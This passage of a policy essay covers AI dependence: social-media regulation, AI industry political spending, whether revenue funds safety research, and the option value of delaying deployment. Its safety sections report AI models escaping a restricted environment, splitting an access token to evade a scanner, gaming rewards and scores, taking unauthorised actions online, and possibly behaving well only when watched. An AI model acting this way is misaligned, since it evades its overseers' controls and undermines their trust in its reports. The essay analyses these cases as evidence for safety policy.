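Children's determination to stay explains only part of this. Half of those who still had accounts told eSafety that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, and 18 percent said it had estimated their age wrongly. About 37 percent had listed their age as 16 or over. Luke Wolfenden, one of the Newcastle researchers, told the Korean broadcaster SBS that only 66 percent of the young people in his study had faced an age check (정 and 신, *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*). The most common check was to type in an age.

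The rule is therefore not yet a test of what happens when most children leave together. But the pressure to join shows some signs of weakening. The share of children who thought that others their age were missing out without social media fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. If fear of missing out keeps people on the platforms, even a ban that many children get around could make it easier to leave later.

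Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65 percent thought the rule had not affected them. But among parents whose children had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share who did not know about it rose from 23 to 33 percent. These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, and three months is a short time to judge a rule whose supporters hope to change what children regard as normal.

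Australia has responded by doubling the rule's maximum fine for systematic failures to A$99 million, and is preparing an enforcement lawsuit. Reddit and a libertarian group have asked the High Court to strike the rule down as a limit on political speech. The court heard the case in early November, according to The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says government*, and has yet to rule.

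Later that month Parliament also passed a broader law that makes platforms responsible for their users' safety. Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 5 percent of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater. The law takes effect in a year. For the largest companies, 5 percent of turnover is a far greater threat than A$99 million.

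### The American trials

American courts began to act in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375 million for misleading people about safety and enabling child exploitation. The next day, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a woman who had used their platforms as a child. The award was only $6 million, but Morris reports in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* that about 9,800 similar cases are still pending. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, plan to appeal the California verdict. In the New Mexico case, a judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million.

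In August, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general during another trial. It will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, plus $5.3 billion if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and make matching payments. Even the full $18 billion would average $1.8 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

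The changes to the product may matter more than the money. Teenagers will get a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram, and a block from midnight to 6am that only a parent can lift. News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) reports that both measures last five years, or ten if other platforms join. Because the night block covers nearly every teenager at once, a teenager who logs off at midnight will miss much less. On Meta's apps, at least, this provides the kind of collective exit that the students could not arrange themselves.

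According to Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement*, the deal lets Meta keep, as the default, a feed its algorithm selects to keep people engaged, though teenagers can choose a chronological one. Florida rejected the deal as too weak.

Social media can still be changed after wide adoption, but change has been slow and partial. Courts and regulators have changed how companies serve children without trying to take the platforms away from adults. It is too early to know whether the changes will improve anyone's health. Meta tied part of its payment to what its rivals do, much as OpenAI and Anthropic want any larger slowdown to include their rivals.

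### Users, advertisers and everyone else

Social media's harms fall mainly on its users and on people who feel left out because they don't use it. Parents can limit some of the damage at home, and a company can protect the next group of children by removing a harmful feature. The catastrophe that AI safety researchers fear would also reach people who had never used AI, and developers might have no chance to improve a later version. Fourteen years passed between Facebook's billionth user and Meta's settlement with the states. A similar delay in dealing with a model that people could no longer control could be fatal.

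Meta sells advertising, and its customers could spend much of the same money elsewhere if Instagram closed. Some small businesses would suffer, but hospitals would still treat patients and banks would still process payments. AI developers, by contrast, increasingly sell work that their customers would otherwise do themselves. This should make AI harder to withdraw than social media once firms have laid off the people who did that work.

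For the same reason, coordination would help less. Students would not miss out if they all gave up TikTok, but hospitals would still need staff to write discharge letters even if they all gave up AI. The student experiment is a better guide to uses of AI in which people mainly compete with each other, such as advertising or job applications. An applicant who is the only one to stop using AI may lose out to the others, but if everyone stopped, each could have about the same chance as before without paying for a subscription.

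## Political spending and opposition to a slowdown

A company that would lose money in a slowdown can spend some of its income on preventing one, and wider use of AI gives it more income to spend. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why this kind of spending often works even when most people would benefit from the policy it blocks. A small group with a lot at stake is easier to organise than a large group whose members each have a little at stake.

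Suppose a pause would cost five companies $1 billion each and benefit 200 million people by $50 each. The total benefit would be $10 billion, twice the cost. But a company with $1 billion at stake will readily hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will give up a weekend to campaign for a $50 benefit. People also get the benefit whether or not they campaign, so they are tempted to leave the campaigning to others. The temptation remains even if the pause might save their lives, because one more volunteer barely changes the odds of getting a pause.

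As AI spreads, more people have a stake in keeping it going, including workers whose jobs depend on it and towns that collect taxes from data centres. If Olson's theory fully explained political outcomes, a pause would become harder to pass each year, however many people wanted one.

### Governments that live on AI revenue

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that replace workers with AI to use their growing profits to influence policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. They expect this influence to increase the companies' profits further.

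Governments currently need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. A government that got most of its revenue from AI profits would have less need to do either. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil money and can be less responsive to its people. Ordering a pause would also cut such a government's own revenue.

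In their view, sharing out the money would not restore the balance, because citizens would then depend on the state more than the state depended on them. Citizens might also vote against a long pause, since it could reduce their payments.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible future and does not measure how much of it has already happened. Most governments still rely heavily on taxing their citizens. But tax revenue from data centres already has political appeal in the United States. In August 2026, President Trump defended data centres by calling the jobs and taxes they bring "enormous", according to Fortune.

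### Two networks of donors

People in the AI industry funded super PACs on both sides of a fight over regulation in the 2026 US midterm elections. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal races.

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, was the larger network at the start. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*. The group wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws.

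Public First started months later to counter it, and wants stronger safeguards. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that its nonprofit arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), so other donors, whom the nonprofit does not have to name, had to pay for the campaigning. Amodei personally gave $1 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to one of Public First's super PACs, so some OpenAI staff were funding the opponents of a group that their president supported.

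The two networks disagree less than their adverts against each other suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that both support some safeguards. Leading the Future backs the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, in the form that passed after the governor weakened its reporting requirements and penalties. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, would accept federal rules that override state laws if those federal rules were comprehensive enough.

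The most expensive contest between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who helped write the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, largely because he had pushed for the stricter version of the act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

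The result is weak evidence that industry money can decide an election, since the losing side spent almost twice as much and the winner did not oppose regulation. It may still have frightened other legislators, who now know that writing an AI law can bring $8 million in spending against them. Leading the Future also lost donor support as a result of the race. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. In October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

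### How much they spent

Published totals for this spending differ mostly because they count different things. The table includes a TechCrunch figure reported in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $27.4 million | TechCrunch, via UA.News | Leading the Future, primaries only |
| $50.7 million | The Intercept (Sledge) | Both networks, primaries only |
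| $79 million | Tech Influence Watch, via Stan | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats, whole election cycle |
| At least $54 million | Bloomberg, via NDTV Profit | Leading the Future, midterms |
| More than $63 million | Bloomberg, via NDTV Profit | Public First, midterms, by its own count |

The two primary figures are consistent and leave about $23 million for Public First. Bloomberg's two figures add up to at least $117 million, $38 million more than the Tech Influence Watch total. State races, which a count of House and Senate seats leaves out, explain some of the gap. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. General advertising and running costs may explain more of it.

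Adding up every committee's payments would overstate the total, because the networks move money between their own committees. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, Leading the Future gave its Democratic and Republican arms $10 million each. The sum would include that money once when it was transferred and again when the arms bought adverts with it.

Pledges are a poor guide too. Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments but ended the election cycle with just over $20 million in the bank. Much of the $140 million was therefore either never paid or spent on something Bloomberg did not count.

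Even the highest total is modest by the standards of 2026. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, and the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million. Fairshake was the model for the AI groups. In 2024 it spent heavily on candidates from both parties who were friendly to the industry, and Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency.

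Companies also lobby Congress directly. Federal disclosure rules require them to report their total lobbying spending each quarter and the subjects they raised, but not which side they took or how much they spent on each subject. A rise in a developer's total could therefore reflect lobbying for or against safety rules.

### What the money bought

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 had won seats in Congress when Bloomberg counted, with two races still uncalled. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won. The difference in win rates, 85 percent versus 59 percent, mainly reflects Leading the Future's preference for likely winners. Shortly before election day, Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

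The adverts rarely mentioned AI, so the wins did not show that voters agreed with the donors about it. One advert in Texas promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior", according to Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026). In a Republican primary in Montana, a super PAC backed by Brockman spent $877,000 on one candidate, whose opponent lost by 30 points and said he could not compete with that kind of money.

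Donors who avoid the subject of AI during a campaign presumably hope the candidates they support will be sympathetic afterwards, but this does not always happen. Leading the Future supported Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida, with over $2 million, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation.

Still, donors who want to block a law need the support of fewer politicians than donors who want to pass one. A bill must pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto. If Congress does nothing, AI development continues. A fairly small group of politicians grateful for donations could therefore be enough to block a pause that required a new law.

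### The midterm results and public opinion

The elections nonetheless went badly for the AI industry. Democrats won control of Congress, and voter anger over data centres helped shape key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Among competitive general-election races, groups linked to Leading the Future spent the most in South Carolina, where they put $4.8 million behind the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had each written a major state AI law, won House seats with Public First's help.

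Voters also approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of respondents said AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 76 percent of the same respondents would oppose a new data centre in their community. Twenty-three percent said data centres were "crucial" to their congressional vote, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor.

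It is hard to say how many votes the issue changed. Voters worried more about the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy, and the war with Iran also hurt Republicans. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost even after saying the state would stop issuing permits for data centres, although his opponent called the pause one "in name only".

A survey of 1,000 adults in August gives somewhat better evidence. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, a Talking Points Memo article by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But some people may have turned against data centres because candidates they already liked were campaigning against them.

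### Whether wider use creates allies

McHugh, Sutton and colleagues report in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that voters in Georgia and Texas elected governors who support some form of data-centre moratorium. This is unusual, because regions normally defend the industries they host, as coal towns have defended mines. Leading the Future concentrated its early spending in Georgia, New York and Texas, where companies are building many data centres. The election results were a serious defeat for the industry, because Texas has more than a quarter of the country's planned data-centre capacity.

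Olson's theory can explain local opposition to data centres. People who live nearby bear the noise and the strain on water and electricity supplies, so they have a strong reason to organise. Most of the benefits go to companies and users elsewhere. Tax revenue has not been enough to win the neighbours over. In polling cited by CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, more people thought a data centre would be good for local tax revenue than bad, but large majorities still did not want one.

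The August survey also suggests that much of the opposition is to the data centres themselves rather than to AI. Sixty-five percent of respondents, including 52 percent of Republicans, opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Some of these opponents might accept a data centre built in a desert that paid for its own power, but others might not, since CBS found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good are also the ones who oppose data centres.

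AI use and opposition to AI thus grew in the same year. Someone can rely on AI at work and still think it is bad for society, much as many students stay on TikTok while wishing it would disappear. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* contrasts AI with cryptocurrency, which only a small minority of Americans own. The comparison suggests that an industry can lobby more easily for a product most people ignore. AI is too visible to ignore, and it threatens people's jobs as well as helping them work.

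The industry has some likely allies among ordinary voters, since anyone who owns technology shares has gained from their rise, as Semafor's *The year tech started losing* points out.

In the midterms, people could vote against a planned data centre without losing the AI assistants they already used. They might react very differently to a government that took those assistants away. The midterms are therefore evidence that wide use of AI has not made the public defend its expansion, but they do not show whether voters would accept the withdrawal of tools they already use.

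### Fighting regulation and fighting a pause

The two networks fought mainly over state laws, reporting rules and penalties. Neither campaigned for a pause, and few candidates proposed one. The RAISE Act, in either version, would not have stopped a training run. Bloomberg notes that both networks promote AI, so the money behind Public First supported regulation and should not count as support for a pause.

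Most of the spending in the two networks' contests came in the primaries, before Amodei called for a slowdown in September, so it shows little about how much the industry would spend to defeat a pause. That amount could be much larger, since leaving its chips idle costs a developer far more than filing safety reports.

A data-centre moratorium comes closer to a pause because it slows the growth of computing power. But developers could keep training new models in the centres they already have, or build elsewhere.

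When several developers asked for a slowdown, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, all said they supported slowing down in some form, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Smaller companies objected, whereas Olson's theory would suggest that the companies with the most money at stake would resist hardest.

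David Bellamy, of the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, thinks his institute's model is about six months behind the best ones. He argues that if everyone stopped, whoever had the strongest model that day would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few companies with the most chips, capital and customers. Perplexity, an American AI company, said people should be sceptical when a company asks for regulation that protects its position. Perplexity has its own interests in the matter and donated to Leading the Future.

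The objection is sound for a freeze that covers every developer, because a freeze would preserve the gap between them, but it is much weaker for a limit on only the most capable models. If Bellamy's estimate is right, his institute could keep working under such a limit and catch up in about six months. Smaller companies would then have a reason to support the limit, at least until they reached it.

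The large companies may sincerely fear their own technology, or they may see that a freeze would protect their lead. OpenAI's leaders have taken conflicting positions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a slowdown and later said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, while its president had given $25 million to the network that wanted light regulation.

Some customers objected too. In September, four people who use AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court, alleging that the companies had made an illegal deal to slow AI development. They say the deal will hold back improvements to their paid subscriptions, which is a different concern from a hospital's fear of losing the model it already uses. They will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and not just that several executives said similar things in public. The exemption from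 competition law that Amodei wants would make such lawsuits harder to win.

Trump has been the loudest opponent of a slowdown. He called fears of AI endangering humanity overblown and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". That argument may have lost some of its appeal. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist quoted by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, said the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" in places where the party needed it to. But until his term ends in January 2029, Trump can veto any law requiring a pause, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

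## The reply that dependence pays for safety work

Some defenders of wide use accept that AI is getting harder to give up, but argue that heavy use also makes it safer. The income that lets AI companies fight regulation also pays for safety researchers and computing time, and everyday use exposes faults that laboratory tests miss. Customers and insurers want reliable products, and governments that rely on AI have a reason to pay people to test it.

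According to this reply, use lowers p, the probability of harm in the earlier inequality p × H > E, even as it raises E, the exit cost. But if the safety work fails to remove a danger, people still face it and by then have more to lose by stopping. The reply therefore holds only if the safety work removes the danger, or at least uncovers it while people would still lose little by stopping.

### The developers' case

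OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with great caution, so OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, its 2019 text generator. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning to make each one safe by studying the one before. It calls this approach iterative deployment and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

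Anthropic argues that safety researchers need the most capable models. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It adds that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need them to produce convincing evidence of the danger. Such models are expensive, and *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that "commercial success allows us to do research on frontier models."

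Both companies profit from this policy, though it could still be right. Anthropic admits that research motivated by safety might speed up the release of dangerous technology. It also says that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would develop AI under less commercial pressure, and describes its own strategy as a bet that makes sense if powerful AI is coming regardless. That argument is a good reason to take part in a race that nobody can stop, but a poor reason to reject a pause that every leading developer would join, because a less careful company could not then take the lead.

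### What the revenue has paid for

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some of the best evidence that a rich company can do a lot of safety work quickly. In a push that began in April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. A small research institute would not have had enough engineers to do this.

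The same month, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks it trains models on) for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults such as scoring that a model could cheat. In February it had also discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards.

Much of this work repaired problems that growth had caused. Anthropic had been producing practice tasks faster than it could check them, and its use of AI agents had outgrown its security. Sales helped pay for both the problems and the repairs. Customers also want reliability and privacy for their own reasons, so it is hard to say how much of the engineers' work reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

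Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, which is too vague to track from year to year. OpenAI was more specific in July 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Fortune reported the following May that the team had never received that much. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk as the company bought more chips, because the pledge covered a fixed amount.

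If safety received a fixed share of the research budget, spending on it would at least grow as fast as spending on other research. If a developer spends 10 percent of its research budget on safety and the budget grows from $10 billion to $40 billion, safety spending rises from $1 billion to $4 billion and other research spending from $9 billion to $36 billion. Both grow fourfold, although the gap between them widens from $8 billion to $32 billion.

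Safety research may progress more slowly than capabilities research even if spending on both grows equally. Researchers can often tell within minutes whether a model has become better at mathematics, but they may need many long runs to learn whether it misbehaves during tasks that last for days. Amodei called for a slowdown partly because he had concluded that investing in risk prevention was not enough on its own.

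### What use reveals

Customers do find faults that tests miss. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after finding no clear reason in its tests to hold the update back. Users found the new version far too flattering, and OpenAI began to roll it back within days. OpenAI had earlier reported, in a post about GPT-3, that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

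A more recent case came from a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), someone told the model to post the results of a programming contest only to the company's Slack. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then published the results. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it where the scanner would not detect it.

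OpenAI paused access, turned these failures into new tests and built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

This is good evidence that developers need to watch models in use, but all of it came from limited use inside OpenAI, without any hospital or bank having to rely on the model. Wider use would probably reveal rarer failures, since more people would try more things, but customers who keep a working fallback can find as many of them as customers who have none.

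Developers also have to notice what a model has done. Anthropic's break-ins happened during tests, and the earliest went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar of Texas. Anthropic began to review its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The spring security push had almost entirely missed outside evaluations, so the extra staff and money did not help there.

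Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, makes a more basic objection to iterative deployment. Precautions that worked for one model may stop working for the next, and a company that waits for visible harm from a rapidly improving technology will respond too late. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive. Iterative deployment works best when each new model fails in ways similar to the last, and when people can survive any new kinds of failure.

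### What customers and insurers demand

Work that customers pay for can also improve safety. Anthropic cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the better ones. The method made chatbots much more useful, and Anthropic counts it as safety research because later alignment methods build on it.

Amodei adds that good practices can spread through competition for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have the same effect. Mowshowitz likes this dynamic but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in. He also thinks Anthropic's standards, which rivals would be copying, are far too low.

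Some missing safeguards are invisible to customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic left those filters off in contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A business using Claude to write software would have had no reason to suspect this.

Insurers could require safety measures as a condition of cover, as fire insurers do with sprinklers, but they can also refuse to insure AI risks. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that WR Berkley and Great American were among the insurers asking US regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI. No insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, so even a careful one would have little reason to charge for the full danger.

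A model that behaves well only when it thinks people are watching would satisfy both customers and inspectors. OpenAI knew why its model had split the access token because the model stated its purpose in its comments and written reasoning. A model that hid its purpose would have been much harder to catch. Training a model against a monitor can make this problem worse by rewarding the model for escaping notice, and Anthropic modified the monitor it uses in training to avoid giving that reward.

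The July incidents show that a model can also behave badly because it believes it is in a test. Mythos 5 worked out that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Reliable behaviour in one setting is therefore weak evidence about behaviour in another.

### Government evaluators

The US and British governments both employ specialists who test frontier models, and their work has been useful. Anthropic says the two teams have "materially improved the security of our systems". In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

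It is less clear that governments pay for safety work because they rely on AI. In 2023, when few officials had used a chatbot for anything important, fear of the technology and hope of leading the field were enough to persuade Britain to commit an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute.

Reliance might also change what a government wants its evaluators to find. The Pentagon's main complaint about Claude was that it might refuse to help during an operation. A department that depends on AI has good reason to pay for tests of whether a model works and whether an enemy can tamper with it, but less reason to welcome a finding that it should switch the model off.

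### Safety research done by AI

Money cannot quickly produce more experienced researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, where promising ideas far outnumber the people available to pursue them. If AI could do some of the research, revenue would buy more safety work, because developers can buy computing time much faster than they can train specialists.

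*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It could also see what the other four had tried. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours or until they stopped making progress.

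The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model's score rose from 0.40 to 0.85 out of 1, the method closed 0.45 of the 0.60 gap, or 75 percent. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests and gave a method no credit unless it improved the model's score on every test. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and did not let the agents copy behaviour from a stronger model.

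The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents also beat the 28 human researchers who took part, though the comparison was uneven. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic compares 85 percent for Claude with 20 percent for humans in its summary, but the human figure is an average across six researchers. Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one.

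In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is promising because developers will eventually need weaker models to help align stronger ones. But Sonnet was improving the model on the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten chosen problems.

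Chen and colleagues first called their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title is more accurate. Agents can make rapid progress when a good test already exists, but nobody has a good test for a model that deliberately hides its aims. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

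Automated safety research also creates a dependence on AI to check the research. In this study, Claude both did the research and checked it for cheating. The checks found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. If agents did try, and the checker had the same fault, it might miss the cheating or let it pass.

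A developer that came to distrust Claude would therefore have to distrust some of its own safety research when it most needed that research. Withdrawing the model would also remove much of the labour needed to find out what was wrong. Human researchers could take over, but only if the developer had kept enough of them doing this work.

### When sales fall

Safety work that depends on sales could lose its funding during a crisis. Suppose a developer has $40 billion in annual sales and spends 5 percent of that, or $2 billion, on safety. If it withdraws products that bring in half its sales, it must double the share to 10 percent to keep spending $2 billion. It would have to do so while customers were leaving and investors were alarmed.

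A pause threatens safety funding much less because existing models stay on sale. Revenue might slip if rivals released better models, and investors might offer less, but the developer could give safety researchers some of the chips it had set aside for training. It could also reassign staff, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model.

Researchers would not soon run out of things to study during a pause. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Some dangers may appear only in more capable models, as Anthropic argued in 2023, but that is a reason to resume development eventually, not to skip the pause.

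### Measuring safety work against exit cost

Safety work can make up for a rising exit cost only by making disaster less likely. Spending figures would not show whether it does, even if every developer published them. They would still help if they separated research on catastrophic risks from ordinary product reliability work, and if outsiders could check them.

In August 2026, after months of rapid growth in sales, Anthropic raised its broad published rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low" from "very low". The change may partly reflect better knowledge of an old danger, but it is no evidence that safety work was advancing faster than the risk.

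Data on the results of safety work over several generations of models would be more useful. Developers could report how long each serious failure went unnoticed and whether their own staff found it first. Outside evaluators could plant hidden faults in models and record how many the safety teams discover, which would help test for behaviour that a model conceals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and outsiders could record when the company meets them.

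Someone would have to measure, over the same period, how hard it is to stop using AI. Hospitals, banks and government offices could switch off their AI for a few days each year and record their losses and how long they took to resume the work by hand. If those losses grew every year while safety teams found no larger share of the planted faults, dependence would be growing faster than safety. If the teams found nearly all of the faults and the losses stayed small, the developers' case would be much stronger.

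## When deploying early is worth the loss of an easy exit

Using an AI system can be the quickest way to find its faults, but use also makes the system harder to give up. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, starting with wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop natural areas that nobody could later restore. People who expect to learn more about an area's value in a few years can act on that knowledge only if they haven't already built there.

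Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value" or "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, it requires an uncertain outcome, a decision that is hard to reverse, and a chance to learn more. When all three are present, even someone who does not mind risk may do better to wait.

### An example with two periods

Suppose a system earns its users $10 million in each of two periods. There is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case it does $100 million of harm in the second period if people are still using it. Users who deploy it in the first period learn whether it is dangerous before the second begins. If they stop using it at that point, they pay an exit cost, c.

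These users earn 10 in the first period. If the system is safe, they earn another 10. If it is dangerous, they can pay c to stop, or carry on and lose 90 (the harm of 100 minus earnings of 10). They stop as long as c is below 90, so deploying at once is worth

10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × c = 18 − 0.2c.

The value of waiting depends on how people learn whether the system is safe. If researchers can find out without deploying it, people who wait give up the first 10 but deploy only if the system is safe, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Deploying at once is then better only if c is below 50.

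If people can learn the truth only through use, those who wait know no more in the second period than in the first. Deploying in the second period would be worth 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10, so they never deploy, and waiting is worth 0. Deploying immediately is better whenever c is below 90.

So for an exit cost between 50 and 90, the right choice depends on whether research can replace use as a source of information. A pause in which nobody learns anything has no option value. This agrees with the more general result in *Information and the concept of option value* that option value cannot exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. That article also finds that some conclusions change when people can develop part of an area instead of all or none of it.

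### Starting with some of the users

The same is true of AI if the exit cost grows with use. Let x be the share of users who get the system in the first period, and let the exit cost be 80x². Doubling the share then quadruples the exit cost, perhaps because fewer people can still do the work unaided. If the system proves safe, everyone gets it in the second period.

The table gives the expected value of starting with different shares of users. The last column assumes that the chance of exposing a danger equals the share of users, so a deployment to 30 percent of users has a 30 percent chance of exposing one.

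| Share deployed at first | Research alone reveals the truth | Any trial reveals the truth | Chance of discovery equals the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 9.56 | 9.56 | 1.19 |
| 75% | 6.50 | 6.50 | 4.25 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A 30 percent deployment earns 3 in the first period and an expected 8 in the second. Users have a 20 percent chance of paying its exit cost, which is only 7.2, so the expected total is 3 + 8 − 1.44 = 9.56. This is higher than the total from either waiting or full deployment, even when research would have revealed the truth anyway.

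Limited deployment does much worse when a small trial reveals little. In the last column, a 30 percent trial that finds nothing wrong still leaves about a 15 percent chance of danger, which is too high to justify expanding. Users would continue the trial even though they would expect to lose money by doing so, because stopping would cost them more. A 75 percent deployment does better, although it leaves a 5 percent chance that a dangerous system goes undetected and reaches everyone.

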